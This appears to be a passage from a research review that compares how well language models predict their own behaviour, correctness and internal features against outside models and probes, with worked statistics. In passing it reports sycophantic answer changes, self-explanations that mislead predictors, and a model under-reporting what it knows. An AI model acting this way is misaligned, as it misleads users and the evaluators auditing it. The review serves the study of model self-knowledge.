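On one task, the target model predicted itself no better than an outside model did. The task was to predict whether a model would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. Llama 70B predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B with 76.5% accuracy. The tendency to change an answer when questioned may be a fairly general trait that an outside model can learn from examples. Since these figures have only Llama 70B as the target, GPT-4o's greater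 general skill could also have offset a small advantage from self-prediction.

Self-prediction training did not make the models noticeably better at other tasks that involve self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, GPT-4o's overall score went from 0.47 to 0.48. A control version of GPT-4o, trained on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, scored 0.49. The one large gain, from 0.26 to 0.41, was on a task about predicting tokens that closely resembles the training.

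Later researchers also compared a model with an outsider, but on questions closer to those an auditor would ask: what the model's internal states represent, why it gave an answer, and what would have changed its behaviour.

### Explaining internal computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe what happens inside a target model. Their "privileged access hypothesis" is that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them.

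One of their tasks was to describe *features*, which are directions in the space of a model's internal states that tend to become active for a particular kind of content. A feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from the same family as Llama 70B. They took features that other researchers had extracted from it, along with automatically generated descriptions of them. They then inserted each feature into the explaining model's input as if it were a token, and trained that model to write the description.

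A language model then judged how closely the explainers' descriptions of 1,550 new features matched the existing ones, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 when it explained itself. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9. Copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5.

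Every explainer received the target's feature and so had access to its internal states, which means this result does not show an inside predictor beating an outside one. The simplest explanation for why the target did better is that the features were in its own format. Each model develops its own way of encoding information during training, so a list of numbers that represents city names in one model may represent nothing recognisable in another. An explainer from another family therefore has to learn the target's format as well as the task.

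Li and colleagues have evidence that format matters a great deal. They first trained a conversion between the internal states of Llama 3.1 70B and those of the target from scratch, together with the rest of the task. When they instead prepared the conversion in advance, by matching the two models' states on ordinary web text, Llama's score rose from 63.9 to 74.1. That removed about five-sixths of its deficit without using any more feature descriptions for training. Close relatives of the target also scored about as well as the target itself.

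Format may not explain all of the target's advantage. The researchers also tested the explainers, which had trained on individual features, on complete internal states. They scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text the state would be active, using a correlation multiplied by 100. The target scored 49.7, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 12.6 with the untrained conversion and 33.8 with the prepared one. The remaining gap might reflect something only the target can use, or an imperfect conversion, since a linear map can translate only some of the differences between two formats.

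The target also needed fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score from the language-model judge, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own final score. This helps anyone who has to pay for the descriptions, and we would expect it if Qwen3-8B were using its early examples to learn the format.

In another task, the researchers ran Qwen3-8B on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" but replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the output would change and what it would become. As explainers, after training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right 64.0% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 54.1%. Without training, Qwen3-8B got both right 5.0% of the time. The format objection applies here too, because the explainers received the replacement state as part of the question.

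The objection does not apply to the third task, which used only text. The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained the explainers to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. This is one of the largest advantages in any of these studies, but self-simulation could explain it. Qwen3-8B can work out the single letter it would answer without the hint, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has to predict which questions Qwen3-8B gets wrong and which wrong answers it gives.

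Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen hints that changed about half of the answers. If the model had the relevant information, it did not report it when asked, so an evaluator who relied on its answers before training would have concluded that it knew almost nothing about the effect of hints.

### Explanations that help someone else predict

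Users usually get explanations from a model rather than predictions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help a third party predict the model. They asked a target model to decide a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. Another model, the predictor, then predicted how the target would decide a similar case that differed in one or two details. It did this once with the target's explanation and once without.

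Their measure, *normalized simulatability gain*, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The explanations raised accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points.

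Any sensible discussion of the case might help the predictor, so these gains do not show that the models know why they answered as they did. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families tested. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, with a gain of 35.9% from their own explanations and 31.7% from the replacements. It was smallest for the Gemma 3 models, at 35.0% and 33.2%.

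An outsider's explanation therefore provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit. For a predictor that is right 70% of the time without an explanation, a 3-point advantage in gain adds 0.9 points of accuracy, or nine more correct predictions in a thousand, so the effect is small, though statistically clear.

The advantage of self-explanations might have been even smaller with better-informed outsiders. Mayne and colleagues did not train the outsiders on the target's behaviour or show them its past decisions. Each outsider only explained why it had given the same answer itself. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave a job soon. GPT-5.2 emphasised how briefly the person had worked there, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers gave the employee more education and a longer time in the job,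 the two models disagreed. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's new answer when given its own explanation, and all five were wrong when given Claude Sonnet 4.5's. An outsider that had seen a few dozen of GPT-5.2's earlier decisions might have noticed how much weight it gives to time in the job, much as a statistician could recover the condo preferences from the training choices.

The reasoning that some models write before answering could also give them an advantage, because it records considerations that an outsider never sees. It cannot be the only source, since the Gemma 3 models do no such reasoning and still had a small lead. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain was 33.9% from its own explanations and 30.5% from GPT-5.2's. Self-simulation is another possible source, since a model could consider how it would decide nearby cases while writing its explanation.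 A more modest possibility is that the associations that lead a model to its answer also shape what it says about the case. The explanation would then be informative even if the model had not examined its own decision.

Some self-explanations misled the predictors. Between 5% and 15% of them left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In a driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight ahead, killing four men instead of four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

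### Predicting the effect of edits to real prompts

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) moved the comparison to behaviour in ordinary use. They ran target models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from users' real conversations with chatbots, and had another model look for unexpected behaviour. An automated investigator then edited the prompts to find out what caused it.

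Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code that generates random numbers. It gave the range of results as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

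Each experiment of this kind provides a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The researchers labelled the answer "yes" if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it moved by at most 15, and they left out cases in between. The "no" cases are not obvious, because the investigator had thought those edits promising enough to test.

To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained each of two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 23,944 questions about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model. They then tested the predictors on 1,497 new questions about Qwen3-8B and 1,392 about Llama. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so a difference in general skill between the two cannot have hidden an advantage in self-prediction.

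Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable outside model from Anthropic, also did about as well without any training on the target. It read the same conversations and answered the same questions. In the main training experiments, which used Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, the self-trained models came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8 on every set of new questions. The training had taught them roughly what a good reader could already work out from the text.

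Comparing a trained target with an untrained outsider can be misleading. Karvonen and colleagues also tested how well models predict whether removing a hint would change the target's answer. When the hint was the user's own opinion about a personal dispute, the error rates they report imply that the trained Qwen3-8B was right about 87% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 about 78%. For hints attached to multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B was right only 65% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 about 83%. An evaluator might have claimed privileged access after running only the first test, or ruled it out after running only the second. Neither comparison would justify a conclusion, because neither includes an outsider trained on the same examples as the target.

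The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.8 tools that translate a target's internal states into words or labelled features. With Gemma 3 27B as the target, Claude's AUC was 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The tools' output often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. One tool, which produces free-form descriptions of internal states, described a causal link for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. The internal states may still contain causal information that the tools fail to extract.

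### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in the predictor's task and in how much information the outsider gets. Positive numbers in the table mean the target did better. The units vary, so the sizes are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | What has to be predicted | What the outsider learned about the target | Target's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, main tasks | A property of a short response | Same kind of training examples as the target | 12.8 and 16.7 points of accuracy |
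| Binder and colleagues, sycophancy | Whether an answer changes when the user questions it | Same kind of training examples as the target | −2.0 points of accuracy |
| Li and colleagues, hints | Whether a one-letter answer changes without the hint, and to what | Same kind of training examples as the target | 25.3 points of accuracy |
| Mayne and colleagues | The decision in a similar case, with the help of an explanation | Only that it gave the same answer in the original case | 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain |
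| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes behaviour in a full response | Same training examples as the target | None in either direction |

Self-simulation explains much of this pattern. The two largest advantages come from tasks where the target can work out a short response before it answers. To simulate itself in the study by Karvonen and colleagues, the target would have to imagine an edited prompt, work out a full response to it, and estimate how often a behaviour would appear across many such responses. No model could do all that in the computation available for a single "yes" or "no".

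The predictors in that study could also read the target's original response. In the experiments by Binder and colleagues, the outside predictor saw only the prompt, so anything it knew about the target had to come from training. When a response shows that the target has misread a parameter name, an outside predictor can spot the mistake without any special knowledge of the target.

Self-simulation does not explain why the target had a large advantage on hints and none on sycophancy, since both tasks involve comparing two short answers. But the outsiders differed in strength. Li and colleagues compared two models of about the same size, while Binder and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the less capable Llama 70B. Li and colleagues also required the explainer to name the new answer, which depends more on the particular model than whether the answer changes does. This requirement does not fully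 explain the advantage, because Qwen3-8B still did better when scored only on whether the answer would change. On that measure, which balances performance on changed and unchanged answers, it scored 87.0 out of 100 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.5.

Karvonen and colleagues were unsure why their result differed from that of Li and colleagues, who had used nearly the same pair of models. They suggest that the effect may depend on small details of the setup. They also suggest that a predictor may have to learn the target's general tendencies before it can use privileged information. Those tendencies are easy to learn when every question is about a hint, but much harder when the questions cover thousands of unrelated behaviours. If the second explanation is right, an advantage should appear as the training set grows.

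Training may also have changed the model's own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues took their labels from the original model, so a self-trained model that had drifted from it would be predicting a slightly different model. To test this, they trained another version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for changing its ordinary responses. The penalty kept its behaviour almost the same as the original's, but its predictions did not improve, so drift is unlikely to have hidden a large advantage for self-prediction.

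The two results may not conflict, because Karvonen and colleagues compared self-trained and cross-trained models only on their broad set of questions, not on hints. A direct test would vary the length of the target's responses while keeping the hints, models and training data the same. If self-simulation explains the target's advantage, that advantage should shrink as its responses lengthen from a single letter to several paragraphs.

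## Predicting right and wrong answers from a model's own states and from other models

Self-simulation can reveal what a model is about to say, but not whether the answer is true. Predicting whether it is true requires some sign that the model has the relevant fact, or a good idea of which facts such models usually have. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic to make this prediction about themselves.

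In "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", Kadavath et al. gave each model an extra output for the probability that it knows the answer to a question, which they call P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at a temperature of 1, then fine-tuned the whole model to predict from the question alone what share of those answers were right. On new TriviaQA questions, their largest model (52 billion parameters) reached an AUC of 0.864.

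Some of this skill carried over to other tasks. After training only on trivia, the model scored 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing short programs and 0.624 on mathematical word problems. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included helpful information. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", it went from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame first.

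A model could produce all of these results without self-knowledge. Any reader can tell that some sums are harder than others, and that an article containing the answer makes a question easier. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that the model might have learned which questions are hard in general, so they compared two models.

The two models had the same design and 12 billion parameters each, but were trained on different text. The researchers trained each model to predict its own successes, then looked at the test questions that only one of them got right, 650 for model A and 826 for model B. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right.

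Each model therefore favoured the questions it could answer, but each had also trained on its own record, and an outsider trained on that record might have favoured the same questions. A second experiment separated the effect of the model from the effect of the record by training both models on both records. In predicting A's successes, the predictor trained from A had an AUC of 0.8633 and the one trained from B had 0.8631. In predicting B's successes, the predictor trained from B had 0.8717 and the one trained from A had 0.8460. The advantage of predicting a model's successes from the model itself was thus 0.0002 for A and 0.0257 for B, an average of about 0.013. Kadavath and colleagues called the results "mixed but encouraging". Confirming a lead this small would require repeated training runs.

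### Fine-tuned models as outsiders

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made the same swap with more models, mainly using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. They fine-tuned each predictor on about 10,000 of a target's results and tested it on about 3,500 more. Some predictors received only the question, while others also received the target's full answer.

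Llama 3 70B predicted from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, with 77.6% accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model of about the same size, predicted Llama's results with 78.2% accuracy. Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always guessing "right" would have been about as accurate as either model. The two figures are therefore weak evidence about whether Llama has special self-knowledge, though Xiao and colleagues take them as evidence against it.

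Their AUC results are more informative. The table shows how much better each target model predicted its own results than the other model did. Averaging the two margins, as in the experiments by Binder and colleagues, cancels differences in general skill between the models.

| Models compared | What the predictor sees | First model's lead on itself | Second model's lead on itself | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
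| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B | Question | +0.031 | −0.006 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Question | −0.007 | +0.025 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Question | −0.032 | +0.042 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B | Question and answer | +0.054 | −0.087 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Question and answer | +0.001 | −0.029 | −0.014 |

When the predictors saw only the question, the targets' average advantage over the outsiders was about as small as in the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues. General skill mattered more, since Qwen3-8B predicted both itself and Qwen2.5-7B better than Qwen2.5-7B did. When the predictors also saw the answer, the targets did slightly worse on average than the outsiders. This would make sense if a model tends to rate its own fresh mistakes as plausible, as Kadavath and colleagues observed, and a model with different gaps in its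 knowledge can detect them.

The researchers also tested five models without fine-tuning, having each judge itself and the other four. The average AUC was 0.685 when a model judged itself and 0.694 when it judged another. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model, including Mistral 7B. It scored 0.844 on Mistral, compared with Mistral's 0.633 on itself.

If predicting correctness is mostly a general skill, training on other models' results should help a predictor. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training one copy of Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models, giving it the name of the model being predicted along with the question and answer. Its AUC averaged 0.866 across the eight, compared with 0.825 for copies each trained on one model's results. It also predicted the results of Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model outside the eight, better than a copy trained on Phi-3-mini's own results did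 (0.876 against 0.853).

The shared predictor made little use of the target's identity. In a version that saw only the letter the target had chosen, removing the target's name lowered the AUC from 0.852 to 0.847. However, a predictor that reads the answer can succeed by identifying the correct one itself. These results suggest that an evaluator can mark the target's answers without the target's help, but they are weaker evidence about whether the target could have predicted its errors before answering.

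### How far a very small outsider gets

Seo and colleagues used sBERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, as their outside predictor. It stores few facts but represents simple properties such as a question's topic. The researchers trained a classifier on sBERT's lists to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, and compared it with a probe, a small neural network that took Llama's internal states as input.

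| Dataset | AUC using sBERT | AUC using the target's states |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (simple facts about people and things) | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81 |
| Mintaka (trivia) | 0.67–0.69 | 0.77 |
| Explain (open-ended requests for a description) | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The ranges are there because Seo and colleagues report slightly different figures in different places. Measured from 0.5, the AUC for guessing, the outside predictor's gain was between 56% and 84% of the probe's. A probe with a published AUC of 0.8 may therefore get most of its advantage over guessing from information in the question.

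Seo and colleagues attribute whatever the outside predictor cannot account for to the target model's self-awareness. They chose a small outside model so that it could not draw on factual knowledge, but this probably makes the unexplained part too large. An outside model with broad factual knowledge would pick up on which facts are obscure, and that is public information. Pimentel and colleagues showed for grammar that weakness in the outside predictor can be mistaken for knowledge in the target.

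The probe still outperformed the outside predictor when the researchers tried to remove shortcuts. On ParaRel topics that were absent from training, the outside predictor fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70, so the gap widened from 0.06 to about 0.13. On HotpotQA, after the researchers removed questions that offer a choice between two options, the outside predictor scored 0.55 and the probe 0.73.

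But an outsider who could see output probabilities would not have needed the probe in these two tests. The researchers told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its leading candidates for the first token. This average gave an AUC of 0.73 on the new ParaRel topics and 0.74 on the reduced HotpotQA set, slightly better than the probe. On the original ParaRel questions, it scored only 0.69 against the probe's 0.89. The probe seems to have relied heavily on topic there, and to have lost its advantage over the target's displayed confidence when topic was no longer useful.

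### Probes on the target and on its peers

sBERT is a weak outsider, and the fine-tuned models that Xiao and colleagues used are not directly comparable with probes. Ashuach and colleagues made a closer comparison by using the same kind of probe on models of similar size. Their three main targets were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each also served as an outsider for the other two, along with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model designed to represent texts instead of writing them.

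For each question, the researchers recorded the internal state at the last token in every fifth layer and trained a linear probe on each layer's states. All probes for a given target were trained to predict whether that target's answer would be right, and differed only in which model supplied the states. The researchers averaged each model's AUC over its layers and defined the *premium gap* as the average AUC from the target's own states minus the highest average AUC from another model's states.

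Three of the datasets test factual recall: Mintaka, with 4,000 questions, and TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with 10,000 each. The other two test mathematics: MATH, with 10,000 competition problems, and GSM1K, with 1,000 school-level word problems. The models answered the HotpotQA questions without the documents that normally come with them, so they had to rely on memory.

On the full datasets, Llama and Qwen had no reliable premium gap. Gemma had a small one on factual questions, but probes on Gemma's states were also unusually good at predicting whether the other models would answer correctly. This suggests that Gemma represents questions better in general. In mathematics, probes on the other language models and the embedding model did as well as probes on the target's own states.

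Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding private knowledge. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If Llama's states reveal whether Llama will succeed, a probe can use them to predict Qwen's success on most questions without learning anything specific to Qwen. (Some agreement is inevitable. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated.)

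The researchers therefore evaluated the probes on *disagreement subsets*, the questions that exactly one of the two compared models answers correctly. They still trained the probes on the full data. For TriviaQA, these subsets contain 1,588 to 2,320 questions, depending on the pair. The table gives the premium gap on all questions and on the subsets. In this analysis, the outsiders also include a 32-billion-parameter model.

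| Target | Questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | All | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Disagreement subset | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Disagreement subset | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | All | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Disagreement subset | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 |

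All nine gaps on the disagreement subsets are positive, with an average of about 0.02. Seven are statistically significant in this analysis, compared with all nine in the main analysis. On MATH, the gaps on the disagreement subsets are between −0.011 and −0.004, so the target has no advantage.

In their summary, Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This is not a 5-point difference in AUC. It is the share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score that the target's own probe covers:

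share = (own AUC − best outside AUC) / (1 − best outside AUC)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the AUC difference of 0.034 corresponds to a share of 6.8%, which implies that the best outside probe scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. The same calculation puts the other own-state probes between roughly 0.50 and 0.57. These scores give little sign that a model's own states predict well which answers it will get right when its peers get them wrong.

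Averaging over layers hides part of the effect. The gap is close to zero in the early layers and becomes reliably positive from about the tenth to the fifteenth. Comparing the best layers instead of the averages gave factual gaps of 0.03 to 0.08. The researchers suggest that the later layers encode whether the model has retrieved the fact, which depends on what that model learned.

Familiarity with particular names could explain part of this. In another experiment, the researchers replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns. Probes on the target's states kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the three factual datasets, but none on GSM1K.

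### Could the selection create the gap?

Choosing questions by disagreement makes the test depend on the target's own results. It also puts outside probes at a particular disadvantage. On these questions, the target is right whenever the other model is wrong, so any sign that the other model is right misleads the probe about the target.

Ashuach and colleagues saw part of this problem. They did not train on the disagreement subsets, because an outside probe could then have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result. But a probe trained on the full data learns that the two models usually succeed together, and it applies this rule to the disagreement subsets, where it is always false.

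This can create a gap even if the target has no private knowledge. In an invented example, a target and a peer each answer 1,000 questions. Half are easy and half are hard, and any reader can tell which are which.

| Questions | Both right | Only the target right | Only the peer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 350 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 500 hard | 50 | 50 | 50 | 350 |

The models agree on 800 of the 1,000 questions. Suppose the target's states reveal only whether a question is easy or hard. The peer's states reveal this too, and also give a faint hint, correct 60% of the time, about whether the peer will succeed. Each probe learns from all 1,000 questions how often the target is right for each combination of signals available to it.

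| Probe | AUC on all 1,000 questions | AUC on the 200 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| On the target's states (difficulty only) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| On the peer's states (difficulty and the faint hint) | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| On the peer's states, if the hint were always correct | 0.86 | 0.13 |

With the faint hint, the peer's probe is slightly better than the target's on the full set. On the disagreements, difficulty does not predict whether the target is right, because the target gets half of the easy questions and half of the hard ones right. The target's probe therefore does no better than guessing, while the hint makes the peer's probe do worse than guessing. This produces a premium gap of 0.05, larger than any of the layer-averaged gaps in the real experiment. A more informative peer would produce a bigger gap.

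The hint might be the peer's private knowledge of itself, in which case the gap would be evidence of private knowledge in the peer rather than the target. But the hint could also be public. For example, the peer might do well on questions about films, and its states might represent that topic more clearly than the target's states do, even though anyone can see that a question is about films. If each model most clearly represents the public features that matter for its own success, every model will show a premium gap when it is the target.

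The researchers' marking method may add to the problem. They counted a factual answer as right if it contained an accepted form of the correct one. If a model habitually writes a nickname missing from the answer key, it will be marked wrong where a peer that writes an accepted form is marked right, and the model's own states may well predict this. Those states would then carry information specific to the target model, but about its wording rather than its knowledge.

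### Replies to the objection

Ashuach and colleagues discuss a related worry, that disagreements are unusually hard questions and might favour a model's own states for reasons unrelated to private knowledge. They reply that difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe about equally, whereas the outside probes lose more. This reasonably answers the worry about difficulty, but it does not rule out selection, which also makes outside probes lose more. In the example with the faint hint, the peer's probe falls by 0.36 and the target's by 0.30.

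The mathematics results show more clearly that selecting questions on which the models disagree does not force outside probes to lose. The researchers selected the mathematical questions in the same way, and the models disagreed slightly more often, but the target showed no advantage. On GSM1K, outside probes even beat the target's own by 0.09 to 0.15 when the researchers compared the best layers. The exact figures are uncertain because the disagreement subsets there have only 142 to 216 questions for pairs of the main models.

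This makes selection less likely to be the full explanation, but doesn't rule it out. The penalty depends on how much the outside probe relies on signs of its own model's success. In mathematics, success may depend mostly on the structure of the problem, which affects all the models similarly. An outside probe could then predict the target's success without using anything specific to its own model, so the penalty would be small. In factual recall, success depends more on what each model happened to learn, so a peer's states may contain more of the misleading signal. Both explanations fit the fact that the gap grows in later layers, since the peer's later layers should also contain more information about its own success.

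An evaluator could avoid the problem by using the conditional method of Hewitt and colleagues, with the peer's states as the baseline, to measure any gain from adding the target's states. The measurement would cover all the questions, without selecting them by the target's results. Such a gain would also be usable in practice, unlike a gain confined to disagreements, since identifying those questions requires first knowing which ones the target gets right.

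Another way to remove the effect of difficulty is to compare right and wrong answers that the same model gives to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, using internal states from early in the reasoning, before the model has committed to an answer. Once the baseline includes the question's difficulty, these states add little to predictions across different questions, but they still help to separate right from wrong answers to a single question. Here too, a second model given the reasoning so far might detect the same signs that the answer will be wrong.

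## Facts a model ranks correctly but does not say

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al.), a test for facts that a model stores but does not express, also compared answers to the same question. Topic and difficulty therefore could not help the probe that ranked the answers.

### Knowledge as a ranking

Suppose the question q asks where the Empire State Building is. Let A be the set of correct answers, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and let W be a set of plausible wrong ones, such as other cities. A scoring method S gives every answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in the right order:

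K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (number of all pairs), for a in A and w in W

As with the AUC, random scores give 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1. Gekhman and colleagues call a score of 1 full knowledge. Ties count as failures. The complete definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one to save computation.

An *external* score may use only the model's output probabilities, while an *internal* score may also use its internal states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score meets this condition:

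average K of the internal score > highest average K of any external score + Δ

The researchers use a significance test to set the margin Δ, which excludes differences that could be due to chance. One good internal score is enough, but it has to beat every possible external score. Nobody can test every external score, so the strength of the claim depends on how good the tested ones are.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three ways to score an answer using the model's probabilities. The first is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. The second adjusts this probability for length by taking its nth root, where n is the number of tokens in the answer. For the third, the researchers show the model the question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability of "correct" rather than "incorrect". This *verification probability* is usually written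 P(True).

They illustrate the measure with the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 9B produced these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Adjusted for length | Verification probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
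| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By answer probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none. Adjusting for length puts "Volvo" below "BMW Group" as well. By verification probability, "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" ranks above two. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, but its scores are so low that a cut-off at 0.5 would reject all six candidates.

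### The experiment

The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered about 1,700 test questions, which asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. They chose these four relations because each question has a single answer that is hard to guess.

For each question, the researchers took the answer the model gives when it picks the most likely token at each step, and sampled 1,000 more at a temperature of 1. They added the dataset's reference answer if the model had not produced it, which happened for 64% of questions. A larger model from another family, Qwen2.5 14B, then marked each candidate as correct or incorrect. In a hand check of 1,080 verdicts, it was over 99% accurate overall, but about one in eleven of the answers it accepted for questions about manufacturers was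 wrong.

The probe beat all three external scores for every model and relation. Its average K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, which was always verification probability. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These differences are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

The gap between the probe and answer probability is less informative, because the choice of candidates puts answer probability at a disadvantage. For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the reference answer. The model almost certainly gave that answer a very low probability, since it never produced it in 1,000 samples. Verification probability doesn't have this disadvantage, so it is the better baseline.

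A higher K does not necessarily lead to much better answers. Using the probe to pick one of the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% for the model's default answer to 23.7%, while picking by answer probability gave 22.3%. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least, going from 22.7% to 23.7%. One reason is that K counts each correctly ranked pair, whereas an answer is selected only if it scores above all the others. The researchers did not report accuracy when picking by verification probability, the strongest external score, so these figures do not show that the probe picks better answers than that score does.

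### Correct answers that never appeared

Gekhman and colleagues also found questions where the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. They report this for 9% of questions under one set of conditions and 7.2% under another.

The 9% are questions where the model never generated the reference answer but the probe still ranked it above all wrong answers. The 7.2% are questions where the model produced no correct answer in any wording and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and the probe ordered every pair correctly.

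The probability condition should exclude very few questions, because an answer with a probability of at least 1% has at most about a 4 in 100,000 chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from wording. In the Volvo example, Gemma never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", but it did produce "Volvo", which is also correct, so the question meets the looser condition and fails the stricter one.

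Luck is unlikely to explain many of these cases. The published counts for the spouse questions imply an average of more than 200 candidates per question, so a random ranking would seldom put the reference answer first. The probe also cannot have learned only which answers the model tends to give. The correct answer in its training examples was the model's default answer, so a probe that had learned only this tendency would have ranked the unsampled reference answers near the bottom.

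If the candidates had always included the reference answer, picking among them with the probe would have given an average accuracy of 32.0%. Sampling from these models can't reach that accuracy, because they almost never generate the answers needed for it.

### Only the probe had training

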